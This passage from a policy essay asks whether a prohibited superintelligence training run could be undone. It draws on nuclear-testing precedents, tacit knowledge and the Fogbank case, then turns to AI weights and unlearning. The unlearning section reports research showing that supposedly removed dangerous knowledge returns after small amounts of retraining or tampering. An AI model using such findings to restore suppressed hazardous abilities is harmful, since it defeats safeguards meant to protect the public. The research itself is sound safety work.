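For a proven violation, the two governments may impose more monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, countries may take "protective actions", which include sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres. These must end once the violator verifiably surrenders or destroys its chip clusters or other assets that could help it build superintelligence. Model weights could well count as such an asset, but the enforcement articles do not expressly require the violator to delete them. Negotiators could easily add a duty to delete known copies and account for the rest. The omission suggests that the drafters rely mainly on controlling hardware, which is probably the right priority, but it leaves unclear whether a violator that has given up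 its chips may keep the weights.

The draft does more to contain methods. It restricts research that would greatly improve general-purpose models or sharply reduce the computation they need, as well as work on better AI chips and on ways to train outside monitored facilities. Countries may not fund, teach or publish anything in the banned category. Any run above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list. A violator that discovered a much better method therefore couldn't simply use it in one of these runs, because inspectors would reject any unlisted technique, even if they didn't understand how good it was. Nobody would check which techniques were used in runs below 10^22 FLOP.

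Each country must also set up a secure way for researchers to report banned discoveries they make by accident, so that officials can keep the discoveries from spreading. The drafters suggest the US Department of Energy's rules for classified information as a model. Such a system could work well for an honest researcher who comes forward early, but after a prohibited run, a whole team already knows the method and has reasons to keep quiet.

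For such people, the draft relies on interviews, checks on where they work, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. The version in *Article IX* of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would also monitor their whereabouts. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work, is a gentler precedent. Paying a violator's staff to do other work might contain their knowledge better than tracking their movements.

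### Feasibility, secrecy and scientific freedom

Scher and colleagues respond to the objection that governments cannot police research. They argue that the number of people involved is manageable, because the leading companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. They expect a determined intelligence agency to notice a large secret project, but concede that a few people with ordinary computers could escape notice, especially if they were working on a different kind of AI. This concession matters more for a violator's methods than for its weights, which still need chips.

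Another objection is that a violator could act too quickly if AI chips still exist. If countries dismantled their chips and chip factories, a violator might need ten years or more to rebuild them, and a leftover model would be nearly useless in the meantime. The drafters accept this reasoning but want people to keep the benefits of existing AI. They are optimistic that strong verification, with the political will to enforce it, would be enough. Anyone who doubts, as Iklé did, that governments would respond in time should find dismantling more attractive than the drafters do.

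Inspections could also expose secrets. Companies would have to show inspectors their training code and data, and armed forces would not want foreigners in their data centres. The draft therefore provides for supervised access, logs of who has seen what, and more automated checks at sensitive sites. Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices from a training facility. These rules make the agreement easier to sign, but they would hinder a search for hidden copies, which is easiest when investigators can take the drives to their own laboratory. The drafters list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

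Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They would not restrict research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, and they point to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists voluntarily agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with DNA. Another precedent is American law, which treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen, though the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. The Asilomar precedent is more appealing but weaker here, because a researcher who has just taken part in a prohibited run has shown no inclination to hold back.

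Scher and colleagues mainly reply that the alternative would be more intrusive. If methods kept improving threefold each year, governments would have to monitor clusters a third as large each year to get the same assurance. The monitoring threshold would fall from 16 H100s to a single chip in about two and a half years, and eventually to home computers. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

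## What states kept after they were caught and punished

India, Pakistan and North Korea are the only states known to have tested nuclear weapons since the CTBT opened for signature in September 1996. None of the three had signed it, so their tests did not breach that treaty, though they went against other rules or promises. Other governments learned of the tests almost at once and punished all three countries, so these cases are the best available evidence on whether punishment can reverse what a state gains from testing. Iran is a similar case, although the disputed knowledge came from enriching uranium and making uranium metal, not from a test.

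### India and Pakistan, 1998

India carried out and announced three underground tests on 11 May 1998 and two more on 13 May. Pakistan announced five on 28 May and a sixth on 30 May. Both governments wanted the world to know, so detection hardly mattered. India said its last two explosions were very small, and foreign seismologists found no clear signal from them.

Neither India nor Pakistan had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons. India broke only its own moratorium, which it had kept for 24 years, according to the Arms Control Association. Pakistan had never tested before. Both defied the norm against testing that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had begun to create. The UN Security Council condemned the tests in *Security Council resolution 1172 (1998) on international peace and security* and demanded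 that both countries stop testing, but it imposed no sanctions.

The main penalties came from an American law, the Glenn Amendment, which Grimmett (2001) explained for the US Congress in *Nuclear Sanctions*. It requires the president to impose sanctions on any country that sets off a nuclear device, unless that country had built and exploded one before 1967. The law covers any device designed to release more nuclear energy than a pound of TNT. President Clinton applied it to India on 13 May and to Pakistan on 30 May. No president had used it before. The United States cut off most aid, arms sales and government credit, opposed loans from the World Bank and similar bodies, and barred American banks from lending to either government except for food purchases.

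The law contained no procedure for ending these sanctions, but Congress began to undo them within two months. In July 1998 it exempted the Department of Agriculture's export credits, which mattered to American farmers. In October it allowed the president to waive several other penalties for a year, and Clinton did so on 1 December. A year later Congress removed the time limit. *Feasible deals with India and Pakistan after the nuclear tests* describes the sanctions as a headache for the administration, because full enforcement would have hurt American business and relations with both countries.

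President George W. Bush lifted the remaining sanctions on India and Pakistan on 22 September 2001, eleven days after the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington. Wagner reported in *Bush Waives Nuclear-Related Sanctions on India, Pakistan* that the administration wanted Pakistan's help against terrorism and preferred to lift the sanctions on both countries at the same time. The United States had made similar exceptions for Pakistan earlier. It cut off aid in 1979 over a secret enrichment plant, then used waivers to keep aid flowing from 1982 to 1990. For most of that period, it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Iklé had expected sanctions to fade in this way.

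The sanctions did do some harm. An American official told Wagner that the ban on selling spare parts had "a strong impact" on Pakistan's armed forces. India's finance minister, Yashwant Sinha, said that apart from some defence supplies the sanctions "had no meaning" for his country's economy. He had reason to play them down, but India's economy was much larger than Pakistan's and less dependent on foreign help, so he may not have exaggerated much.

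Neither India nor Pakistan gave up anything it had learned. Brookings' *Our Misguided South Asia Nuclear Policy*, written while both were under sanctions, argued that this knowledge "cannot be unlearned" and that hoping for a South Asia without nuclear weapons was unrealistic. SIPRI's 2026 estimates give India 190 warheads and Pakistan 170, according to The Wire, though neither has tested since 1998. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which the main exporters of nuclear technology had set up in response to India's first test in 1974, exempted India from its ban on nuclear trade with countries in India's position.

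The difference in duration helps explain why such a penalty is weak. Suppose that the results of a test are worth b a year to the tester for B years, and that sanctions cost it c a year for T years. If the government values all years equally, testing pays when

bB > cT.

India has been able to use its nuclear test results for 28 years and was under some form of test sanctions for three years and four months. To outweigh the benefit of the results, the sanctions would have had to do India more than eight times as much harm each year as the results did good. A government that cares mainly about the next few years would give the sanctions more weight than this comparison does, but most of them lasted less than three years.

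It is less clear how much India and Pakistan learned from the tests. India had exploded a device in 1974, and both countries could almost certainly have built simple fission weapons without the 1998 tests. In 2009 K. Santhanam, one of the scientists who had run the Indian series, said publicly that its thermonuclear device had fallen well short of the planned yield. The Indian government denied it. If Santhanam was right, India kept the measurements but had no proven hydrogen bomb, and it has since refrained from testing a better one. The threat of renewed sanctions may be one reason. If so, sanctions helped prevent India from learning more, even though they did not take away what it had learned in 1998.

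Whether the breach was recoverable depends on what each government wanted. Pakistan responded to India's tests with its own 17 days later, a restorative measure in Iklé's sense, and neither country has since gained a decisive nuclear advantage over the other. But Pakistan's tests were a further setback for governments that wanted to keep both countries from becoming open nuclear powers.

### North Korea's six tests

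North Korea left the NPT in 2003, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *North Korea*, though some governments dispute that it left lawfully. In 1992 it had agreed with South Korea that neither would test nuclear weapons. Its first test, in October 2006, broke that agreement and what the CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* calls the de facto norm against testing. The Security Council then ordered it not to test again, so its five later tests broke a binding resolution.

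Monitors detected all of North Korea's tests quickly. North Korea announced the first test six days in advance. More than 20 of the CTBTO's seismic stations recorded it, although the network was only 60% operational, and two weeks later a station in Canada, 7,500 km away, picked up radioactive xenon that confirmed the explosion was nuclear. For the third test, the CTBTO sent data to its member states before North Korea had said anything. The signal from the sixth test reached Norway in 11 minutes, according to NORSAR's *Summing up the nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017*.

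*DPRK Nuclear Explosion Yields from Teleseismic Modeling* (Lay, 2021) estimated the yields of the six explosions by comparing their seismic records from distant stations with one another. The table lists each estimate with the Security Council resolution that followed the test.

| Test | Estimated yield | Resolution | Days from test to resolution | Main new penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 1.4–1.8 kt | 1718 | 5 | Bans on trade in heavy weapons and luxury goods |
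| 25 May 2009 | 5.0–5.4 kt | 1874 | 18 | Wider arms embargo; more cargo inspections |
| 12 February 2013 | 13.2–15.5 kt | 2094 | 23 | Limits on banking and cash transfers |
| 6 January 2016 | About 11 kt | 2270 | 56 | Restrictions on coal and iron exports; inspection of all cargo |
| 9 September 2016 | 18.8 kt | 2321 | 82 | Cap on coal exports |
| 3 September 2017 | 208–250 kt | 2375 | 8 | Ban on textile exports; cap on imports of refined oil |

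The ratios between these yields are more reliable than the yields themselves. Lay assumed the fifth test was 18.8 kt and calculated the others from it, but nobody outside North Korea knows the rock at the site well enough to be sure of that figure. Other estimates put the third test at only 6 or 7 kt. *2017 North Korean nuclear test order of magnitude larger than previous tests* (2019), an AGU press release on earlier work by Lay and three colleagues, gives a range of 148 to 328 kt for the sixth test and cites an American intelligence estimate of 140 kt. By any of these estimates, the yield grew about a hundredfold in eleven years, while the Security Council added penalties after every test.

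The UN Security Council took longest over the two resolutions of 2016, probably because they restricted North Korea's coal exports. China bought most of that coal and could veto any resolution. Faster votes would not have changed what North Korea learned, since it had its measurements within a second of each explosion.

North Korea's first two nuclear tests show how a state can learn from a partial failure. It had reportedly told China to expect a yield of about 4 kt from the 2006 test, and got perhaps a quarter to a half of that. The second test reached roughly the original target, and state media said the results had helped "satisfactorily settle the scientific and technological problems". The sanctions imposed between the tests, in 2006, did not prevent North Korea from correcting the failure.

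It is harder to establish what North Korea learned from the whole series, because the main evidence is its own statements. Open Nuclear Network's *Backgrounder* concluded that the first two tests used a fairly compact device, the next three used devices that produced more energy for their weight, and the sixth used a two-stage thermonuclear weapon. 38 North's *Revisiting North Korea's Nuclear Tests* (2026) argued that the third, fourth and fifth tests may have used more advanced designs than analysts had assumed. On that view, North Korea can probably already fit warheads to many of its missiles, and may be confident enough to field the Hwasan-31, a small warhead that it displayed in 2023 and has never tested.

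If this is right, North Korea can design weapons of kinds it has never exploded, and it has lost little by going nine years without a test. But the article deliberately sets aside the possibility that the official statements are disinformation. North Korea has good reason to exaggerate, and a warhead its designers trust might not work. The seismic records are better evidence. They can't show the size or weight of a device, but they do show that the sixth explosion was much larger than a simple fission bomb would normally produce.

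In 2018 North Korea announced that it had achieved its goals, promised to stop testing and blew up the entrances to two of its test tunnels. Like France, it kept the results of its tests after closing the site. It could also reverse the closure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026), the International Atomic Energy Agency saw work to restore the tunnels starting in March 2022, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged in 2025 that the country could conduct a seventh test whenever it chose.

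The UN sanctions on North Korea have lasted 20 years and are still formally in force, but their enforcement has weakened. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored them. In 2025 the commander of American forces in South Korea said that Russia was sharing more space, nuclear and missile technology with North Korea in return for help in its war against Ukraine.

Estimates of North Korea's present arsenal vary widely. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) suggests that the country has assembled about 60 warheads and has material for at least 30 more. According to CNA's *South Korea estimates North Korea has up to 120 nuclear warheads* (2026), South Korea's defence minister put the number at 80 to 120 in August, a day after President Trump said 57. Xinhua's *Top DPRK leader inspects nuclear materials production sites* (2026)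 reports that on 25 November Kim Jong Un toured sites that produce nuclear material and reviewed the year's output.

The size of North Korea's arsenal depends on its production of plutonium and enriched uranium at least as much as on the knowledge it gained from tests. Sanctions might have slowed that production and kept the arsenal smaller than it would otherwise be. The tests matter because they gave North Korea's leaders reason to believe that the weapons would work, and other governments reason to fear that they would.

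For the United States and its allies, this comes close to a breach that nobody could recover from. They could destroy North Korea in a war, but they have not been able to deny it a deterrent. American intelligence agencies say Kim regards nuclear weapons as a "guarantor of regime security" and has no intention of giving them up. In Iklé's terms, the gain, G, is then worth almost as much as the regime's survival, and it is hard to think of a loss short of the regime's overthrow that would exceed it.

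### Iran's centrifuges and uranium metal

Iran has never tested a nuclear weapon. In a 2015 agreement known as the JCPOA, it accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The most important limits concerned enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the form that can sustain a fast chain reaction. Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders linked in groups called cascades. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and the next year Iran began to exceed the limits. Iran says that its programme is peaceful and that the American withdrawal justified exceeding the limits.

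The JCPOA was a political commitment, not a treaty, although the Security Council had endorsed it in resolution 2231. Iran broke that commitment by exceeding the deal's limits. As an NPT member, Iran also has a separate, binding duty to account for its nuclear material to the IAEA, and European governments accused it of falling short of that duty too.

In November 2022 Iran announced that it was expanding enrichment at Fordow and Natanz well beyond the limits. After a Security Council meeting on 19 December, a joint statement by Britain, France and Germany, known together as the E3 (2022), said that this gave Iran "irreversible knowledge gains". In March 2023 the E3 (2023) used almost the same words about Iran's work on uranium metal, which is especially sensitive because a bomb's core needs metal, while power stations mostly use uranium oxide. A statement published by the UK government also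 called the knowledge gained from running advanced centrifuges irreversible. EEAS's *EU Briefing on behalf of the High Representative* called the "proliferation implications" of Iran's research and development irreversible.

None of these statements specifies what Iran had learned. The three governments were also pressing Iran to stop, and calling a loss permanent is a good way to make a demand sound urgent. But the reasoning behind the phrase is sound. The time a country needs to enrich enough uranium for a weapon is roughly

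time = enrichment work needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × work each does per year).

Engineers who have run advanced centrifuges for several years know which designs last, how to connect them and what makes them fail. If they can build machines that do five times as much work, they need only a fifth as many for the same result, and can put them in a smaller building that is easier to hide.

When the E3 made its first statement, Iran had twice that year turned down a deal to return to full compliance. Under such a deal, it could have shipped its enriched uranium abroad and dismantled its new centrifuges. But its engineers would have kept their experience, so the old limits would have given other governments less warning of a later rush to build a weapon. The same problem arises with Nitze's standard, because the violator needs less time to turn a breach into an advantage. The knowledge was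 irreversible, but in 2022 negotiators could still have offset the advantage it gave Iran with stricter limits, such as fewer centrifuges or more inspections.

Iran's case resembles a prohibited training run more closely than the others do. Iran learned by operating equipment over months and years while other governments watched, and it gained both a product and know-how. The enriched uranium is a little like a model's weights, and the engineers' experience is a little like the methods used to train it, but uranium is easier to contain than weights because nobody can copy it.

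Since then Iran has suffered much worse than sanctions. In June 2025 Israel bombed its nuclear sites and killed some of its nuclear scientists, and on 22 June the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. In September the E3 brought back the UN sanctions that the JCPOA had suspended. The bombing was meant more to prevent than to punish, but it is relevant to the same question because it removed much of the equipment Iran had used to acquire its knowledge.

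President Trump said that the American strikes had obliterated the sites. A week and a half later, the Pentagon estimated that the strikes had set the programme back by one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought that Iran could have some centrifuges enriching uranium again within months, and said that nobody could undo its knowledge or its industrial capacity. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that bombs could not destroy the science of enrichment. Araghchi wanted to discourage further attacks and the Pentagon wanted to show success, but they agreed that Iran could rebuild. The Pentagon's estimate assumes that the people who would rebuild the programme still know how.

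The material may have survived too. The IAEA estimated that just before the attacks Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors lost access to the bombed sites and could not verify the uranium's location in the following months. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. The estimates from 2025 exclude any damage since then. Further bombing could have lengthened the time Iran would need, but it could not have removed what surviving engineers know, for the reason Grossi gave.

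### The states that did not test

India, Pakistan, North Korea and Iran kept their knowledge under very different penalties. India and Pakistan faced mild sanctions for a few years, North Korea has faced severe ones for two decades, and Iran has been bombed. A longer or harsher penalty might have changed what these governments did next. But cutting off credit and textile exports makes a country poorer and bombing destroys its centrifuges, and it is hard to see how any penalty of this kind could have removed what the four countries had learned.

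Punishment may deter other states from testing even if the punished states keep what they learned. A list of punished states can't show how often this happens, because it leaves out every state that was deterred. Suppose that ten governments consider testing and fear of sanctions stops seven. The other three test, are punished and keep their results. The list would look the same if only three governments had ever considered testing and sanctions had deterred nobody.

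The states on the list are also unusual, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how a government with less to gain or more foreign trade to lose would act. A government that tests despite a known penalty probably either values the results very highly, as North Korea does, or expects a light penalty, as India could reasonably have done.

Two cases provide some direct evidence of deterrence. South Africa abandoned preparations for a test in 1977 under foreign pressure. In December 1995 American officials confronted India with signs of activity at its test site, and India did not go ahead, probably in part because it feared sanctions. In 1998 India hid its preparations from American satellites and tested. The pressure of 1995 had only delayed India, but it kept India without the results for more than two years, which is more than the sanctions imposed after the 1998 tests achieved.

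Only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon in this century, although many other countries have the industry to build one. Sanctions are only part of the reason. Most of these countries have promised under the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections, several rely on American protection, and many have probably never wanted a bomb. Nobody knows how many would have tested if India, Pakistan and North Korea had gone unpunished.

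The selection problem is much less serious for the claim that testers keep what they learn, because that claim rests on how the penalties work, and none of them removed knowledge from any state. Punishing a tester must therefore be useful mostly for its effect on later decisions, by the same government or by others. If so, the waivers for India and Pakistan may have done more harm than the sanctions' small effect on either country would suggest, because any government considering a test could see how soon the United States had granted them.

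## Whether knowledge, once gained, can be lost or destroyed

Sanctions and bombs did not take away what testers had learned, but people lose skills they stop using. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that weapons design depends heavily on such skills, and that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would have uninvented the weapons in "an important (though qualified) sense". This seriously challenges the claim that the results of a test are irreversible, because the knowledge could be lost without anyone seizing or erasing anything.

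### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The two sociologists distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can put into words, numbers or drawings, from tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and documents do not fully convey, such as how to ride a bicycle. Once enough copies of a document exist, only a catastrophe could destroy the knowledge it contains. Tacit knowledge lasts only while people practise it and pass it on. After a halt of perhaps two generations, a state might still have its blueprints but nobody who could build a weapon from them without repeating much of the original research.

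"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons," by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), first looks at the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought the bomb would be easy to design once the plutonium was ready. The first plan for the laboratory called for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later it had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on explosives, metals and electronics. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that technological skill had turned out to be just as important as nuclear physics.

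They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired laboratory staff. Designers said their simulation codes accounted for 95% of the physics at best and sometimes only half, and they relied on judgement for the rest. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the measured yield. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and in the late 1980s the United States had only 50 to 70 good ones. One designer had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook and failed. Factory workers also had specialized skills, such as judging by eye whether a metal surface was clean enough to bond.

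Many of these designers opposed a test ban, and the more their work depended on judgement, the stronger their case for more tests. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their codes. A better objection is that most of the designers had worked on compact modern weapons with little margin for error, while a heavy, simple bomb has more.

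### Programmes that started from somebody else's work

If documents were enough, a country that obtained another's design should have been able to copy it quickly. The table shows how long five programmes took, based on dates from MacKenzie and Spinardi.

| Programme | Start | First explosion | Help with the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | British scientists at Los Alamos |
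| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A diagram and detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | More than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Shredded but legible notes left by Soviet advisers |

Soviet designers set out to copy the American plutonium bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led them, later said that Fuchs's information had done little to reduce the experimental work, because they had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Officials had asked him why he needed as many as 70 people, but he ended up needing many times that number.

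The British team wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid "all the laborious Los Alamos work". They knew what the finished parts should be like but often didn't know how to make them. A 1944 plan gave the whole atomic research establishment fewer than 400 staff, and by 1952 the programme had over 5,000. American officials said that Pakistan later received a proven design from China and still took several years to master it.

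These dates can't show how long the design work took, because every country in the table also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and the countries differed in budget and urgency. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted this, and also conceded that a country can learn some of the relevant skills from nuclear power or conventional explosives, and that a crude bomb might require fewer of those skills.

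A more important limit is that the table shows how hard it is for newcomers to learn from other people's documents. A state that has just tested a weapon still employs the people who designed it, so losing their skill becomes a problem only once they are gone.

### Fogbank

The best-known example of a country losing its own knowledge involves Fogbank, the codename of a classified material used in some American warheads, including the W76, which submarines carry. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s. Production stopped, and the government later dismantled everything except a small pilot plant. By 2000, when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began a programme to refurbish the W76, almost all the staff who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left, and the agency had few records of the process. This account comes from *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the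 Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

NNSA planned to open a new facility in March 2005 and spend two years relearning the process. The facility opened about a year late, and in March 2007 the agency found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort to fix them failed, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. The extra cost was $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant on standby.

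Besides lost knowledge, GAO blamed NNSA's unrealistic construction schedule, its insufficient use of the pilot plant, and its failure to work on a substitute until 2007. NNSA denied that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank. In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said that retirements had only complicated rebuilding a closed facility, and that the new material was at least as good as the old. The Center itself thought the GAO report showed terrible management, not a lack of expertise.

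The denial is hard to accept in full. According to a Los Alamos journal article described in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, staff reconstructed the process from historical records and produced a purer material than the original. But the warhead needed the old impurity, so they had to change the process to restore it. The records apparently did not explain that the impurity was necessary, perhaps because nobody in the 1980s had known. If so, even the retired workers could not have passed this knowledge on.

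Fogbank shows that a country can lose part of its know-how in less than twenty years and later recover it. The United States was making usable Fogbank again about eight years after it decided to, and the overrun was around 2% of a programme then expected to cost $3.1 billion. The lost knowledge was about manufacturing, while the results of old nuclear tests kept their value throughout. The Navy preferred Fogbank to a substitute because of its proven test record.

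### South Africa

By 1991, the South African government had secretly dismantled all seven nuclear devices from a programme active in the 1980s, according to Kelley (2023), who took part in the inspections. South African History Online describes six as complete and the seventh as partly built. It adds that the government destroyed an estimated 12,000 documents, later explained as an attempt to stop any successor government from rebuilding the weapons.

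President F. W. de Klerk revealed South Africa's nuclear weapons programme on 24 March 1993. The International Atomic Energy Agency then had to add nuclear weapons experts to its inspection team, according to von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos. Shredding documents had not erased the engineers' memories, and Harris, in *South Africa Nuclear Weapons and Secrecy*, reports evidence that some of the relevant records survived.

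South Africa has not tried to build another weapon, so nobody knows how quickly it could have built one. Nor did it have any test results to destroy, since it had abandoned its preparations for a test in 1977. The case mostly shows what a willing government can do. Ritchie (2023) argues in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that irreversible disarmament means unmaking a whole system of materials, skills and institutions, including the tacit knowledge. Other governments would find it very hard to impose that on a violator that wanted to keep its weapons.

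### Whether forgetting comes soon enough

A state that wants to recover its nuclear weapons skills usually has extensive records to draw on. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2020) describes an archive of tens of millions of original items, some from the wartime project. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of notebooks, welding procedures and data from Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made plutonium cores from 1952 to 1989. Such records may omit something essential, as happened with Fogbank, but they give a returning designer far more information than the designers of 1943 had.

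Modern equipment helps too. By the mid-1990s anyone could buy a computer as fast as those the American weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s. However, equipment does not replace skilled staff. Iraq lacked them, so although it bought specialised furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras before 1991, it still had no final weapon design.

Laboratories can also train new designers without nuclear tests. In 2005 NNSA's head, Linton Brooks, said that everyone still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment could fit in one bus, according to Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*. But the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* reports that simulations and non-nuclear experiments have since helped the laboratories recruit and train a new generation, although senior managers still say that reliability ultimately rests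 on expert judgement.

That judgement is hard to assess when nobody can test it. During the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, American designers came to trust their codes more, especially as experienced colleagues left. A later test showed that they had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on some weapons.

Forgetting is usually too slow to undo a breach. Suppose that 5% of the people who understand a design leave each year and nobody replaces them. The share remaining after t years is 0.95ᵗ, which is 77% after five years, 60% after ten and 21% after thirty. A violator that can deploy its weapon within ten years will do so while most of its experts are still at work. It can also avoid the loss by retaining and training people.

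MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is more useful for a world that has already disarmed. They suggested that after a long enough halt, rebuilding an arsenal would take so much effort that intelligence agencies might detect the attempt before it succeeded. By Nitze's standard, this loss of skill would make a future breach easier to recover from, because the injured states would have more time to respond, but it would do little about a breach that had just happened.

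### What AI developers write down

An AI developer records far more of its work than a weapons factory does. The weights, code, settings and logs of a training run are all files. The staff's unrecorded knowledge is mostly judgement about which findings from small experiments will hold in a large run, which data to distrust, and when an odd jump in the model's error is a reason to stop.

Leading developers publish too little for outsiders to measure how much they depend on such judgement. Published accounts suggest that developers soon build some of it into software. *OPT* (Zhang et al., 2022) reported that hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts in two months while Meta trained the model. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a much larger cluster. Only three problems in that period needed significant manual work,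 because software handled the rest.

Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault is harder to automate. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how a team at Hugging Face trained a small model on 11 trillion tokens. After about a trillion, the model was doing worse than it should have. The team had trained a similar model before and knew which parts of the system were new, so it could trace the fault to the way the software set the starting weights on different chips, and it restarted the run. Another team might have taken much longer to find the mistake, but now anyone can read about it.

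Companies still seem to value the people very highly. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Such offers are weak evidence about tacit knowledge, because a company may also want to weaken a rival, or to learn things the recruits could have written down but cannot legally copy.

A ban on large runs would create the kind of halt that MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind. Nobody could lawfully practise dealing with faults that appear only in runs on tens of thousands of chips, and that skill might fade. But the MIRI draft would let developers keep training small models, which uses many of the skills that large runs need. Losing its team would probably slow down a violator that had kept its code and logs, but it would not have to start again.

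### Why saved weights work without their makers

A large model's weights share features with both of MacKenzie and Spinardi's categories. They resemble tacit knowledge because nobody can fully put into words what they encode, but they are also a list of numbers that a computer can copy exactly.

To run the model, a program turns text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a fixed series of calculations, and gets a probability for each possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The effects of the developers' decisions, such as how they chose their data or rescued a failing run, are already in the weights, so someone who downloads gpt-oss-120B can use it without knowing about those decisions or speaking to anyone at OpenAI.

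A computer can check in minutes whether two copies of a weights file are identical. Two warheads of the same design can differ slightly, and MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees had to judge whether those differences mattered. In the late 1980s, designers at one laboratory handled 150 to 200 queries a month for each weapon system about scratched or otherwise imperfect parts.

Files can still become unusable if drives fail or old software stops working. The owner can guard against drive failure by making fresh copies, and a competent programmer with a description of the model's architecture can rewrite the code that runs it. Improving the model takes more skill, so a violator that loses its staff may be able to run the model but not improve it.

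### Removing an ability but keeping the model

Deleting every copy of a model would remove all its abilities. Researchers have also tried "unlearning", which means removing a single dangerous ability and keeping the rest. Li and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, tested this with multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make weapons. After unlearning, a small open model's score on the biology questions fell from about 64% to 31%, where guessing would give 25%. Its general-knowledge score fell by only about one percentage point.

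But a model that no longer gives an answer may still contain it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the facts they had supposedly unlearned, then tested them on others that could not be inferred from these. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy. Since the retraining did not include the tested facts, the information must still have been in the weights. Che and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, likewise found that very little further training could undo the leading unlearning methods of the time.

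Keeping the knowledge out from the start has worked better. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered texts about dangerous biology out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on what remained. These models withstood more than ten times as much retraining on the subject as models treated with earlier methods, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

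Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, sought a similar result without starting from scratch. They first made a model unlearn something, then trained a partly randomised copy on its outputs. The copy learned the abilities that the first model still displayed, but much less of what unlearning had suppressed without removing. It was nearly as robust as a model trained only on filtered data, and took 60 to 80% of the computation.

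These two methods are promising for a developer that wants to release a safer model. They are less useful after a prohibited run, because each takes a lot of new training and the violator could keep the original weights. A government that let the violator keep a model unlearned by ordinary methods would be relying on the violator not to train it further.

The researchers in all five studies also had a fairly clear body of knowledge to remove or leave out. The MIRI researchers worry about much more general abilities, such as reasoning, planning and doing research. No one can list the texts that teach a model to reason, and a model that had really lost that ability would not be worth keeping.

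## Whether proof that something is possible speeds others

Even if a violator deleted its model and its staff never worked on AI again, other people would still know that the prohibited run had succeeded. They can learn three things from a breach. The first is demonstrated feasibility, the knowledge that the thing is possible, which anyone who hears of the success has. The second is an outline of how the violator did it, including which approach worked, on what scale and at what cost. The third is full instructions, such as blueprints or code.

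Demonstrated feasibility matters most to the people who control the money. Suppose a project costs C and would be worth V if it succeeded, and its backers put the chance of success at p. They should fund it if

pV > C.

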